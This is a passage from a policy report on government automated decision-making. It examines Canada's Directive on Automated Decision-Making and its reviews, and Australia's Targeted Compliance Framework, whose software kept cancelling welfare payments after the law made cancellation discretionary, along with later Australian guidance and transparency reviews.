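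Mabkhout compared the register with the 32 published assessments and concluded that the directive's effects were still relatively limited. She accepted that the directive does not cover every system in the register. About 160 of the 409 systems were in production, and the number of these that the directive might cover can be roughly estimated. A decision about a person nearly always uses personal information, and Das and colleagues found that 21.4% of all the registered systems used it. If the same share applies to systems in production, about 34 of them used personal information. The register did not specify the data for another 24.4% of systems. If those resemble the rest, the figure rises to about 45.

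On that estimate, 32 assessments could mean that most departments had complied. But the estimate is rough, and the two lists do not cover the same systems. Some systems that use personal information play no part in decisions about people, while decisions about businesses may need no personal information. The directive also applies to software that follows written rules, which may have an assessment without appearing in a register of AI. The register also includes the tax agency, and some of its systems may predate April 2020. The available totals cannot show whether departments complied almost fully or failed to assess half of the relevant systems.

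A list that matched each system to its assessment would settle much of this. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa recommended linking the register to the available assessments. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include a system's purpose, developer, status and data, but not its impact level or whether the directive applies.

The 86% figure for internal use describes where departments use systems, so it can include systems that affect people outside government. One tool, for example, highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. An officer could miss a detail that the tool didn't highlight and reject an application as a result. The directive can cover such a tool even though its users are public servants.

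Das and colleagues concluded that the register mostly leaves out three things that affect an official's discretion: how staff exercise judgement, what training they receive and how uncertain a system's results are. Entries for some pilots acknowledged uncertainty, but others emphasised accuracy or efficiency, and many mentioned no limitations. According to its entry, software that checks identity documents for Social Insurance Numbers works when "certain criteria are met", but there is no explanation of what happens when they are not. Das and colleagues argue that such entries present AI as a reliable tool when it is part of a decision that people may want to contest.

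This criticism applies to the register as a public record. Das and colleagues studied the wording of its entries and did not observe how officials work, so an entry that omits training does not show that staff had none. Their coding was also interpretive, and they did not calculate agreement between independent coders. Their point about accountability does not depend on these limitations, because a person who wants to know whether an officer can override a system will not usually learn it from the register.

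### Chinook and the edge of the directive

There has been disagreement over whether the directive covers Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process applications. The dispute shows how much depends on a department's own reading of the scope. Under the guide on scope that the Government of Canada published in June 2025, neither the absence of AI nor the fact that an officer made every final decision would exempt such a tool.

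A third defence, which could succeed, is that the directive does not cover a system that a department developed or procured before April 2020 unless the department has significantly modified it since. Upgrading the tool's analytical capabilities or using it for a new group of clients would count as a significant change, but maintenance and security patches would not. Whether the directive covers Chinook therefore depends partly on its history of updates, which applicants cannot easily examine.

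The same test leaves a gap for software that learns from past cases. Under the guide, retraining a model does not bring an old system under the directive if its analytical capabilities stay broadly the same. Suppose the drought department had bought its model for late applications in 2019, then retrained it in 2024 on files from a year when officers were unusually strict. The retrained model would probably refuse more farmers. They would consider that a significant change, but the department could reasonably decide that it was not, because the model's capabilities would be the same as before.

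### The third review and the 2023 amendments

The Secretariat has revised the directive mostly through scheduled reviews. The first, in 2020 and 2021, clarified existing requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality. The second produced guidance on interpreting it. The third led to the first large change in the directive's scope.

Until then the directive covered only services to people and businesses outside government. Bitar and colleagues noted that academics, journalists and ministers' offices had objected to this limit, and that the objections grew after reports that departments were using AI in hiring. Software could screen out a candidate for a federal job without any of the directive's protections. The review also found that departments had no clear date for publishing an assessment, that the directive did not define a "meaningful explanation", and that departments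 did not have to release the results of peer reviews.

The amendments took effect on 25 April 2023. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), they extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and employee security screening. Departments had to publish the assessment, along with the peer review or a summary of it, before launching a system. The amendments also strengthened the rules on bias testing, data and explanations, and added assessment questions about why the department wanted to automate and how this might affect people with disabilities.

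Systems that departments developed or procured from 25 April 2023, when the amendments took effect, had until 25 October 2023 to comply. Existing systems had until 25 April 2024 to meet five new measures that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed: explanations, bias testing, data control, peer review, and an analysis of how a system affects people of different genders and backgrounds. An older system could therefore operate for a year after the amendments without a published peer review.

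Publishing the peer review partly makes up for the weakness of a department scoring its own system. Before 2023, portal readers saw only the department's answers. A published review lets them compare those answers with an expert's opinion, except at Level I, where the directive still requires no review.

The new rule on explanations could matter more to people with unusual cases. Bitar and colleagues had recommended that an explanation cover the system's role in the decision, the data it used, how it processed them and what it produced. Suppose a model rejects the farmer who applied late because he was caring for a neighbour's cattle. If his rejection letter described the model's role, he would learn that software had assessed his circumstances and could more easily argue that no official had considered them.

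The 2023 text kept the earlier rule on human involvement for each level. Bitar and colleagues had acknowledged that people tend to see software's results as objective, and that this could interfere with human review in serious cases, but they recommended no remedy. The existing requirement to train staff remained the main protection.

The amendments also changed the directive's review cycle from six months to two years. Mabkhout writes that the shorter cycle had kept the directive under constant revision and made it hard to consult people properly. The amendments let the Chief Information Officer, who oversees the directive, request an extra review when necessary.

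### The fourth review and the 2025 edition

The fourth review began in the summer of 2024. That autumn, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published slides that listed "increase and verify departmental compliance" as one of the review's goals, which implies that the Secretariat was not satisfied with the evidence of compliance it had. It proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for a programme approve each assessment before publication. The same official would sign a summary of how the system met the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would publish a yearly digest of these summaries.

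Under the older rules, the Secretariat could easily see the assessments that departments had published but had no comparable way to find the ones they had never done. A signed summary for each new system would attach a person's name to the claim of compliance and give the Secretariat something to check. It would not help with a department that has wrongly concluded that the directive does not apply, because that department would have no reason to send a summary.

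The proposals on human involvement were more modest. They included the power to override systems at Levels I and II, and a duty for departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and every override, and to use these records to find and correct problems. For example, if officers repeatedly overrode the drought model for farmers with caring responsibilities, the records would show a gap in the model, and the department could then correct it for later farmers in the same position.

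Such records would show little about a system that officers rarely override. The clause did not require departments to publish the number of overrides or to record how long an officer spent on a case before agreeing.

The Secretariat also proposed a list of unacceptable uses of AI, including scoring people by their social behaviour, inferring ethnicity from physical features, and taking police action against someone solely because of a predicted probability of crime. The list would set firm limits on automation, which the directive had lacked. However, uses are listed because of the harm they cause, regardless of whether the law grants discretion, so a system that refuses every late drought application would not be included.

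New questions in the assessment came closer to addressing unusual cases. One draft question was about how seriously people would be affected if the system wrongly included or overlooked them. Others were about whether the system considered only relevant information and whether its rules were directly related to the decision.

Consultation closed on 8 January 2025, and the amended directive appeared later that year. Mabkhout's account of its clauses shows that it kept several of the proposals. Departments must have the final assessment approved before they publish it, and must test and monitor systems for breaches of human rights. They must also tell people about all available ways to challenge a decision, where the earlier text required only "any applicable" ones. The Secretariat's page on the assessment tool, updated in October 2025, refers to a second reporting clause, the clause where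 the draft had put the signed summary.

The clause numbers in the amended directive suggest other changes. The duty to check a system's data was clause 6.3.3 in the 2023 edition, but Mabkhout cites it as clause 6.3.5, so the Treasury Board inserted two clauses ahead of it. The draft had placed the duty to record overrides at that point, so that duty was probably adopted. The rules on human decisions changed little. Mabkhout still describes the directive as requiring a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV.

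| Subject | 2021 edition | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Services to clients outside government | Internal services too, such as hiring | Internal and external services |
| Human final decision | Levels III and IV | Levels III and IV | Levels III and IV |
| Impact assessment | Required, with no clear date for publication | Publication before launch | Approval, then publication before launch |
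| Review of the directive | Every six months | Every two years | Every two years |

The draft also removed the exemption for the seven bodies that report to Parliament. The June 2025 guide does not list them among the excluded institutions, which suggests that the Board accepted this change. The Canada Revenue Agency remained outside the directive, because the Treasury Board cannot change the agency's founding statute by amending a directive.

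Departments that had started work under the old questionnaire could use it until 31 December 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Assessments from that year may therefore have used different questions, so their scores may not be comparable.

### The main criticisms and the Treasury Board's answers

A common criticism is that departments assess themselves by answering the questions that produce their scores. Mabkhout cites the legal scholar Daniel Mockle, who observes that the assessment is not an external evaluation. A department that wants to automate has an interest in a low score, because a lower level brings fewer duties. To address this, the Secretariat relies mainly on peer review, which starts at Level II, and on approval by a named senior official. It published its guide for reviewers in January 2025.

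Secretariat staff accept that the quality of assessments has varied. Benoit Deshaies, who co-wrote the third review, told the World Privacy Forum that technical experts without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to complete an assessment. Information technology departments had often handled the early ones. Dawn Hall, another co-author, said that immigration assessments had improved since staff from more disciplines took part. These comments suggest that some weak assessments came from a lack of knowledge rather than an attempt to keep the score down.

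The lack of a standard made compliance harder. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told parliamentarians that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but nobody had developed one. For instance, the directive tells departments to test for unfair outcomes, but two departments could run very different tests and both say they had complied.

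Enforcement has attracted stronger criticism. The third review listed the possible consequences of non-compliance, from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive, although they still thought the framework could help to hold officials accountable. But by 2022 departments had published only five assessments in three years, and unused sanctions give them little reason to publish sooner.

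Mabkhout adds that the Treasury Board has a stronger means of enforcement, since departments need its approval to fund their operations and could lose money if they ignore its directives. She also cites the scholar Henderson, who doubts that anyone except the responsible assistant deputy minister would face consequences, and thinks even that official would face them only if someone chose to impose them. The signed summary makes the official easier to identify but does not make a penalty more likely.

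People affected by a decision gain little from either lever. Mabkhout, drawing on a 2021 article by Scassa, notes that the directive gives them no remedy of their own. The Secretariat's proposal that appeals be "timely, effective, and easy to access" would improve existing routes.

Criticism of the directive's exclusions has been the most effective, since the Treasury Board acted on some of it by extending protection to employees in 2023. Others remain excluded, including taxpayers, because the directive does not cover the agency that assesses their returns, and people subject to national security systems. Mabkhout also cites Scassa's broader 2021 objection that the directive governs only a specific part of decision-making and that no other directive governs the rest of the government's AI. The June 2025 guide partly addresses this by stating that other federal rules, such as those on privacy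 and security, still apply, but those rules do not require anyone to preserve an official's discretion.

The criticism most relevant to discretion concerns the levels at which the directive does require a person. Mabkhout argues that the directive does not deal with automation bias, people's tendency to trust software too readily. She cites Scassa and the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who argue that a system which steers officials towards certain outcomes can unlawfully fetter their discretion. Australia's Administrative Review Council had warned against such steering in the third of its 2004 principles.

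The Secretariat has responded with training and, in the fourth review, with the proposals on overrides. Neither gives officials more time to read a file. The directive also does not require officials to see the applicant's account before the software's recommendation, which would be a simple way to reduce the software's influence.

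## 2018 to 2025: Australian welfare payments cancelled without the discretion the law required

Australia started the Targeted Compliance Framework on 1 July 2018, while Robodebt, another automated welfare scheme, was still running. The framework penalises unemployed people who fail to do what the government requires in return for their payments. In April 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically for more than two years.

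The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the scheme's rules. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, pays people and imposes the financial penalties. Organisations contracted by DEWR, known as providers, deal directly with most job seekers.

### How missed obligations build up

Job seekers must agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happens when someone repeatedly misses these obligations and the provider sees no valid reason:

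| Failure | What follows |
|---|---|
| First and second | A demerit point each time |
| Third | A demerit, then an interview in which the provider checks whether the person can meet the plan |
| Fourth | A demerit |
| Fifth | A demerit, then an assessment by Services Australia |
| Sixth | Loss of one week's payment |
| Seventh | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Eighth | Cancellation, with no payment for four weeks and a new application |

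The last three steps are in the "Penalty Zone", which people enter only if Services Australia finds them capable of meeting their plan. If it finds they are not, their demerits return to zero. People can leave the Penalty Zone by meeting every requirement for three months.

When the Ombudsman reported, the main payment for job seekers was usually between $715 and $837 a fortnight. One estimate of the poverty line for a single adult was $978, and few recipients would therefore have had savings to cover four weeks without income.

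### The change from "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gives the power to cancel payments to the head of DEWR, who delegates it to officers at Services Australia. Under the original version, the official "must" impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. An amending Act that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may".

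Officials still had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse, such as illness or homelessness. If not, they now also had to decide whether a penalty was the right response. The bill's explanatory memorandum stated that officials could decide against a penalty if it would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate. It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

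Before the law changed on 8 April 2022, the software did not restrict any discretion. Once an officer had found that there was no excuse, there was only one lawful result, and social security law allowed a computer to make decisions. Even the Administrative Review Council's 2004 principles would have permitted this. After the change, the same automatic step fettered a discretion, although nobody had altered the software.

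### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose in May 2023 a job seeker already has five demerits and has served the first two penalties. He oversleeps, misses a nine o'clock appointment with his provider and arrives at two in the afternoon. The provider decides he had no valid reason and records a failure.

The system suspends his payment at once. In the earlier stages he would have had five business days to explain himself or reconnect with the provider. Services Australia's computer then checks his record for an exemption on the day of the failure.

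Next, an officer speaks to him and considers whether he had a reasonable excuse. If the officer records a finding that oversleeping is not one, the software immediately cancels the payment. If he has a partner and receives $715.10 a fortnight, he loses $1,430.20.

Between the finding and the cancellation, the officer should have considered whether four weeks without income was a suitable response to arriving five hours late, and could have decided not to cancel the payment. The system had no step for this decision, and according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the officers did not consider the question either.

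The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, most often because of medical conditions or confusion about the requirement. Human review therefore worked for the question that officers knew about, but the system wrongly treated their answer to it as the answer to both questions.

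The job seeker would have found it hard to discover the mistake. Services Australia's template letter gave the lack of a reasonable excuse as the reason for cancellation, and put the information about reviews in small print at the end. He could challenge the decision, but nothing in that explanation would suggest that an official had been free not to cancel his payment.

### Why the agencies left the software alone

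DEWR told the Ombudsman the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it did not plan to change them. Its policy staff understood that the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed the department's lawyers knew this. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR said its lawyers had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

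Services Australia came close to finding the problem. On 23 April 2021 it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". It met DEWR four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was not meant to change existing processes, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view. The government introduced the bill a month after the meeting.

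DEWR's account is plausible, since the explanatory memorandum also said that the government expected no change in practice. But the officials relied on the amendment's purpose and paid too little attention to its wording. The word "may" required someone to make a choice, and under the existing practice nobody did.

### Which parts of the practice guide the agencies missed

The Ombudsman assessed the case against the 2025 edition of the practice guide, which came out after the cancellations had stopped. The most relevant advice was McMillan's from 2007, that every business rule should have a known source and a named owner to keep it up to date. The rule "no reasonable excuse, so cancel" came from section 42AF(2), and anyone who checked that section after 8 April 2022 would have found that it no longer supported the rule.

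Testing also failed to catch the problem, because DEWR checked its software against business rules that were themselves out of date. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that the legislation did not support, but staff assumed that it supported these cancellations.

The Ombudsman's 2025 guide advises agencies to begin testing with the legislation, to test again each time they modify a system, and to monitor its decisions throughout its life. DEWR modified the system several times while the unlawful cancellations continued, releasing fixes for other errors in 2023 and 2024. A test that began with section 42AF(2) on any of those occasions should have exposed the outdated rule. But the agencies did not change the system for the 2022 amendment, so the advice on retesting would not have given them a reason to test it that April. Monitoring should have caught the error, but not by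 any fixed date. A rule that agencies must retest whenever the relevant law changes would have given them a reason to test the system when the amendment took effect.

The system departed most clearly from the guide by failing to keep the discretion open. The guide advises that a system should not constrain officials in using a discretion or cause them to overlook something the law requires them to consider. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that this system did both. DEWR also did not get the outside legal advice that the guide recommends before automating a discretion, probably because it did not realise that an existing automatic step had become discretionary.

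### Whether an override would have helped

An override would probably have helped very few people. Neither agency had changed its procedures to mention the new discretion, so officers would have seen the cancellation as legally correct and had no reason to override it.

Services Australia could restore a payment when an officer accepted a reasonable excuse soon after the cancellation, a practice the 2022 amendment was partly meant to support. This could help someone who produced a medical certificate a day late, but not the man who overslept, because he had no reasonable excuse.

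An override also comes too late, because the law required an official to consider, before the payment stopped, whether to cancel it. If no official sees a case beforehand, the override depends on the person complaining, which is difficult for someone who has just lost their income and may not know that cancellation was optional.

A compulsory step before cancellation would have worked better. After an officer made a finding on the excuse, the software could have required a separate decision on whether to impose the penalty, with reasons either way. This would at least have made it clear to officers that the decision was theirs, though they would still have needed training, or they might have chosen the penalty every time.

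### The discovery and the first investigation

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. Its head paused cancellations under section 42AF(2) on 4 July 2024, without a public announcement.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He thought the draft advice gave it enough certainty to act well before July. In his view, DEWR passed the risk on to job seekers by waiting. DEWR did not brief his office until late November 2024.

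The Ombudsman published his first report on 6 August 2025. He found that the cancellations were unlawful and affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after the July pause under a different provision, section 42AM, which DEWR did not pause until September.

The total of 964 covers only cancellations. The amendment also gave officials discretion over the one-week and two-week penalties, which DEWR continued to impose until 6 March 2025. Services Australia accepted roughly 13,000 alleged failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and there were only 985 cancellations, so most of the penalties were probably for one or two weeks.

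DEWR had also failed to create the Digital Protections Framework, a safeguard that Parliament required in the same amending Act. The framework was meant to set rules on fairness, transparency and human rights for online employment services. DEWR said it had delayed the framework after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that it would fit the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later. The Act set no deadline, but he thought DEWR should have acted as soon as reasonably practicable. The framework was still a draft when the Commission reported, more than a year after Parliament had required it.

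He made seven recommendations. The first was that cancellations not resume until DEWR was satisfied that its policies and systems complied with the law, and the second was that DEWR issue the overdue framework. To address the causes of the error, he recommended a guide to who must check automated systems when staff draft legislation, yearly training on discretion, and continuing checks that the scheme complied with the law. The last two recommendations were a plan to find and correct errors, and faster action when an automated system might harm vulnerable people. DEWR accepted all seven, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it.

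In a separate review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable, and it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. Earlier faults support that judgement, including two programming errors that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long and affected 1,165 job seekers.

### The second report and the repayments

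In December 2025 the Ombudsman published a second report, on whether the decisions and the repayments were fair. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, but on average 16% of the people using providers. About a quarter of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. These figures do not show that the cancellations themselves caused the disparity, because providers had already made many decisions about these people.

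The report's findings cast doubt on those earlier decisions. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the job seekers it assessed could not meet the plans that providers had set. The main reason for this finding was information that the person had not disclosed before. The Ombudsman found that providers passed on little background, so the outcome often depended on how well people could explain their difficulties to an officer they had never met.

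DEWR reviewed each of the 985 cancellations to decide whether an officer with discretion would probably not have cancelled the payment. Its instructions for the review, *Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration*, told staff to weigh circumstances such as insecure housing, poor literacy, grief and caring duties together. Much of the list came from the existing rules on reasonable excuses, but staff could also consider how a cancellation might affect the person.

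By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of $872,963.80. This suggests that the missing step could have changed the result for about two thirds of the group. That share may be too high because reviewers could use facts that the original officer did not have, or too low because only 54 of the 361 people DEWR asked for more information replied. Of those 54, 37 succeeded, so some of the people who never replied would probably have succeeded too.

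The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this process unfair because it asked people to find old evidence after the agencies had made an error. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. Anyone with further losses, such as penalties for missed bills, had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by December 2025. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

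The second report made eight recommendations, including written reasons for penalties, better records from providers and closer supervision of their decisions. One was to give people in the Penalty Zone five days to respond before the system suspended their payments. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. Services Australia marked the one on suspensions "not accepted", saying it was a policy matter for DEWR.

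### What has happened since

In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), DEWR promised that a person would consider a job seeker's circumstances before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for missed obligations. The government set aside $44 million to repair the scheme, most of it for human decision-makers, according to the news site The Point (2026).

Simon Duggan, the head of DEWR, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) that penalties under section 42AF(2) would stay paused until the new human safeguards were in place, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027.

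Cancellations under section 42AM, for people who do not re-engage within four weeks of a notice to do so, resumed earlier, on 26 October 2026. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* explains that, since a process change in December 2020, the software had used the wrong dates to calculate the four weeks. The department corrected the dates and rewrote the notices. It has also begun inviting people to claim compensation for cancellations between December 2020 and the end of 2025.

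The number of people affected by that fault could be far larger than 964. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) reported more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in one year before the pause, though not all were necessarily wrong. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the Centre objected that payments could again stop without human oversight. DEWR's description of the repairs covers dates, notices and guidance, but does not mention an official looking at each case first. DEWR's December 2025 promise arguably covered these cancellations too.

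The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft after public consultation in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required it.

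## 2023 to 2026: Australia's new guide and the move towards legislation

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations about automated decisions in general. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the Australian government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review and business rules open to independent experts. The law firm Holding Redlich notes that this recommendation also called for departments to explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how the process works. In recommendation 17.2, the Commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

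Both recommendations used the word "consider", so the government could accept them without promising a law. In a September 2026 speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the independent MP Kate Chaney told parliament that the government had accepted both but had not implemented either.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation on a legal framework, which ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. In March 2025, while the department was considering the responses, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and two other agencies issued a new edition of the practice guide.

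### The March 2025 guide

The new edition is more cautious about discretion than the 2019 one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman now advises agencies not to automate a discretion until they have sought independent external legal advice. The Ombudsman's reason is that automation can fetter the discretion, produce irrational results or mishandle relevant considerations. If the lawyers have doubts but do not call the plan unlawful, the agency must still decide how much doubt to accept.

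For the drought grant, the department would map each step of the decision and mark where the law calls for judgement, which should identify the power to accept late applications. Unless its lawyers supported automating that step, the software would stop there and help an official decide. It could set out the relevant factors and link to the Act, but it must not constrain the official's choice, and it should expressly state that the final decision is theirs.

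Under the guide's advice on reasons, the system should record the official's reasoning so that the audit trail shows every point where someone used judgement. A printout of the outcome is not enough for the person affected. The statement of reasons they receive should normally explain why the official chose this decision over the alternatives.

That advice would have made the fault in the unlawful welfare cancellations hard to miss, because anyone drafting a letter that had to explain why the official chose to cancel the payment would have found that no official had made the choice.

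The guide's checklist is less clear about discretion than its main text. One question is whether the system has "appropriately modelled" the parts of a decision that involve discretion, and another is whether reviewers have checked that the rules do not model those parts too narrowly. Modelling could mean showing an official a list of factors or writing a rule that determines the outcome. A project officer using only the checklist could reasonably conclude that a broad enough rule is acceptable.

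The Ombudsman also advises agencies to be ready to make decisions manually. If a law changes before programmers can update the system, the agency can add an alert to it, turn off the affected parts, and have a trained officer make the decision and explain it to the applicant. As in 2019, this advice covers failures and delayed updates, not applicants with unusual circumstances.

One faulty rule can produce a very large number of invalid decisions, so agencies should plan for mass errors before a system starts. The plan should cover how to find the errors and measure their effect. Possible remedies include suspending the decisions, remaking them one at a time, and waiving debts on a large scale. In the welfare case, ten months passed between the first legal warning and the pause in cancellations. A plan that specified how much legal doubt should trigger a suspension could have shortened the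 delay, although the guide leaves agencies to choose the trigger.

The guide recommends more scrutiny and a plan for remedying errors when a decision could seriously harm someone, and less scrutiny when its effects are brief and easy to reverse. Canada's impact levels follow similar reasoning, but the Australian guide has no levels, no score and no point at which a human must make the final decision. Two agencies could therefore judge the same system's effects differently and both believe they had followed the advice.

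One checklist item is whether the agency has ensured that the system does not have "a significant detrimental and irreversible impact" on people. Taken literally, this would be a very strict test, because few agencies could promise that about software that refuses disability payments. But the checklist is not mandatory, so an agency can skip this item.

### Writing an override into an Act

Software that makes decisions under an Act needs Parliament's express permission, and the provision that gives permission can also let an official override the result. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, explains to agencies what such provisions should contain in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), updated that November.

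A senior person, such as the minister or the head of the department, arranges for the system to be used. The Act lists the powers that the system may use, and the agency can exclude some, such as the power to review other decisions. The Act must also make a named position responsible for the results, usually by treating the system's decision as that person's own. OPC calls this a requirement to nominate a natural person, but its examples include a body with its own legal personality, and a provision that named such a body would leave no individual responsible.

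OPC warns that automating a decision is riskier the more human thought it requires. Before asking for a provision that would automate a discretion, an agency should get legal advice and consult the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees will later examine whether the system could fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that need individual attention.

One suggestion in the November note is hard to reconcile with that warning. The note suggests that an agency automating discretionary decisions might need written procedures that list when an official would always, or never, make a particular decision. For the drought grant, "always accept an application from a farmer who was in hospital on the closing date" would do little harm. "Never accept an application more than sixty days late" would exclude a farmer who had spent three months in hospital. OPC's wording covers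 both kinds of rule, although the second clearly fetters the official's discretion.

The override is a substitution clause, which lets a person replace the system's decision with their own. Section 495B of the Migration Act 1958 is an early and narrow example. It allows the minister to substitute a decision that is more favourable to the applicant if the computer program that made the original decision was not functioning correctly. For example, a faulty program might refuse a student's visa because it treats a valid English test as expired. The law treats that refusal as the minister's own decision, and an official generally needs a legal power to reopen a final decision. Without section 495B, an official who noticed the mistake could not simply change it.

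The section would probably not help a student if a clerk had typed the wrong test date, because the program would have worked correctly on false information. It would help even less if the program had correctly applied a rule that was too rigid for the student's circumstances. The minister also has no duty to consider using the power, so a student who asks for a substitute decision has no right to an answer.

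OPC's November note describes a broader clause, which lets the person who arranged for the system substitute a decision if satisfied that the system's decision is not the "correct or preferable" one. Australian tribunals use the same phrase. It means the correct decision where the law allows only one result, and the preferable one where the law leaves a choice. Under such a clause, a senior official could correct the clerk's date. The official could also accept the drought application that arrived four days late, even though the software had applied its rule as written.

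Under such a clause, the power belongs to the senior person who arranged for the system, so the officer who takes the farmer's call can use it only if the Act permits delegation. OPC asks agencies to consider whether that senior person must respond to requests, and whether to set a time limit. The broader clause allows changes that leave a person worse off, so without a time limit a department could replace a grant with a refusal long after the farmer had spent the money. Agencies also have to settle whether a tribunal can review the substituted decision.

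Like any override, a substitution clause operates only after the system has decided, so it would not have made the automatic welfare cancellations lawful.

Whether officials currently have such a power depends on the Act. *Use of automated decision making by government*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, counted 46 provisions in Acts that authorise automated decisions. Some only grant permission, while more recent ones add safeguards. The department gave the Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024 as an example of a more complete set of safeguards.

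By March 2026 OPC had shortened its advice. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) omits the suggestion about written procedures, which was the advice most likely to encourage fettering. It also omits the wording of the substitution power, the details that agencies should publish and the practice of notifying each person affected. OPC tells agencies to expect transparency requirements and safeguards, and to ask the Attorney-General's Department what these currently are. Substitution clauses are probably still standard, since OPC continues to ask how they interact with review. But the public can no longer learn from the note what safeguards a new provision should have.

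### The review of 23 agencies' websites

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information law as well as privacy, tested whether people could find out which agencies automate decisions. It published the results in January 2026 as *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. It found 64 statutes that permit automated decisions, across 12 ministerial portfolios, and 23 agencies that could rely on them. The figure of 64 is higher than the 46 provisions the Attorney-General's Department had counted earlier, perhaps because Parliament had passed new Acts or the two searches used different definitions.

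The reviewers ran keyword searches and looked at each agency's website, its statement on the use of AI and its plan under the Information Publication Scheme, the part of the Freedom of Information Act that requires agencies to publish how they operate. They asked whether an ordinary person could learn from fairly simple searches that the agency used automated decisions. If an agency had disclosed nothing, they looked for outside evidence, such as media reports and submissions.

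| What agencies published under the scheme | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed that they use automated decisions | 4 | 17% |
| Mentioned automated decisions without confirming use | 9 | 39% |
| Did not mention them | 10 | 43% |

The four agencies that disclosed their use of automation did not make clear how they used it. None of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on the subject. According to the OAIC's *ICON alert edition 23*, outside evidence suggested that two of the other 19 were probably automating decisions, and the reviewers could not tell either way for the remaining 17.

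These figures show how little the public can find out, but not that 19 agencies were hiding something. An agency may have permission to automate and never use it, or have an internal policy that it hasn't published, and the reviewers did not check with the agencies. The firmest evidence of non-disclosure is that, of the six agencies that disclosed automated systems or probably had them, two had said nothing. The Ombudsman had advised agencies seven months earlier to make information about their automated systems public, and most had evidently not made it easy to find.

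The reviewers also had a legal reason to object to the gaps. Under section 10 of the Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known the rule. If the drought software refuses every late applicant who leaves the reasons box empty, and the department has never published that rule, a farmer who would have filled in the box had they known could have a good argument against the refusal.

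The OAIC recommended that agencies publish the statute that permits automation, whether they use it, the types of system involved, a list of the decisions with examples, and any policy on when to automate. It added a section on automated decisions to its guidelines on 27 July 2026, according to the OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30* (2026). It did not specifically recommend that agencies state whether an official can override a system, though a published policy might include this.

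### The rules on AI and on privacy

The government's policy on the responsible use of AI took effect on 1 September 2024. According to the Ombudsman's guide, departments must name officials accountable for carrying out the policy and for reporting high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, and must publish a statement on their use of AI. The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. The Ombudsman told agencies to check for later versions because the rules were still developing.

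This policy binds the departments it covers, but it applies only to AI. The law firm article on Mondaq contrasts it with the OAIC's recommendations, which cover every type of automated decision. A program can average someone's income or cancel a payment after a fixed finding without using AI, so agencies can remove an official's discretion without coming under the policy.

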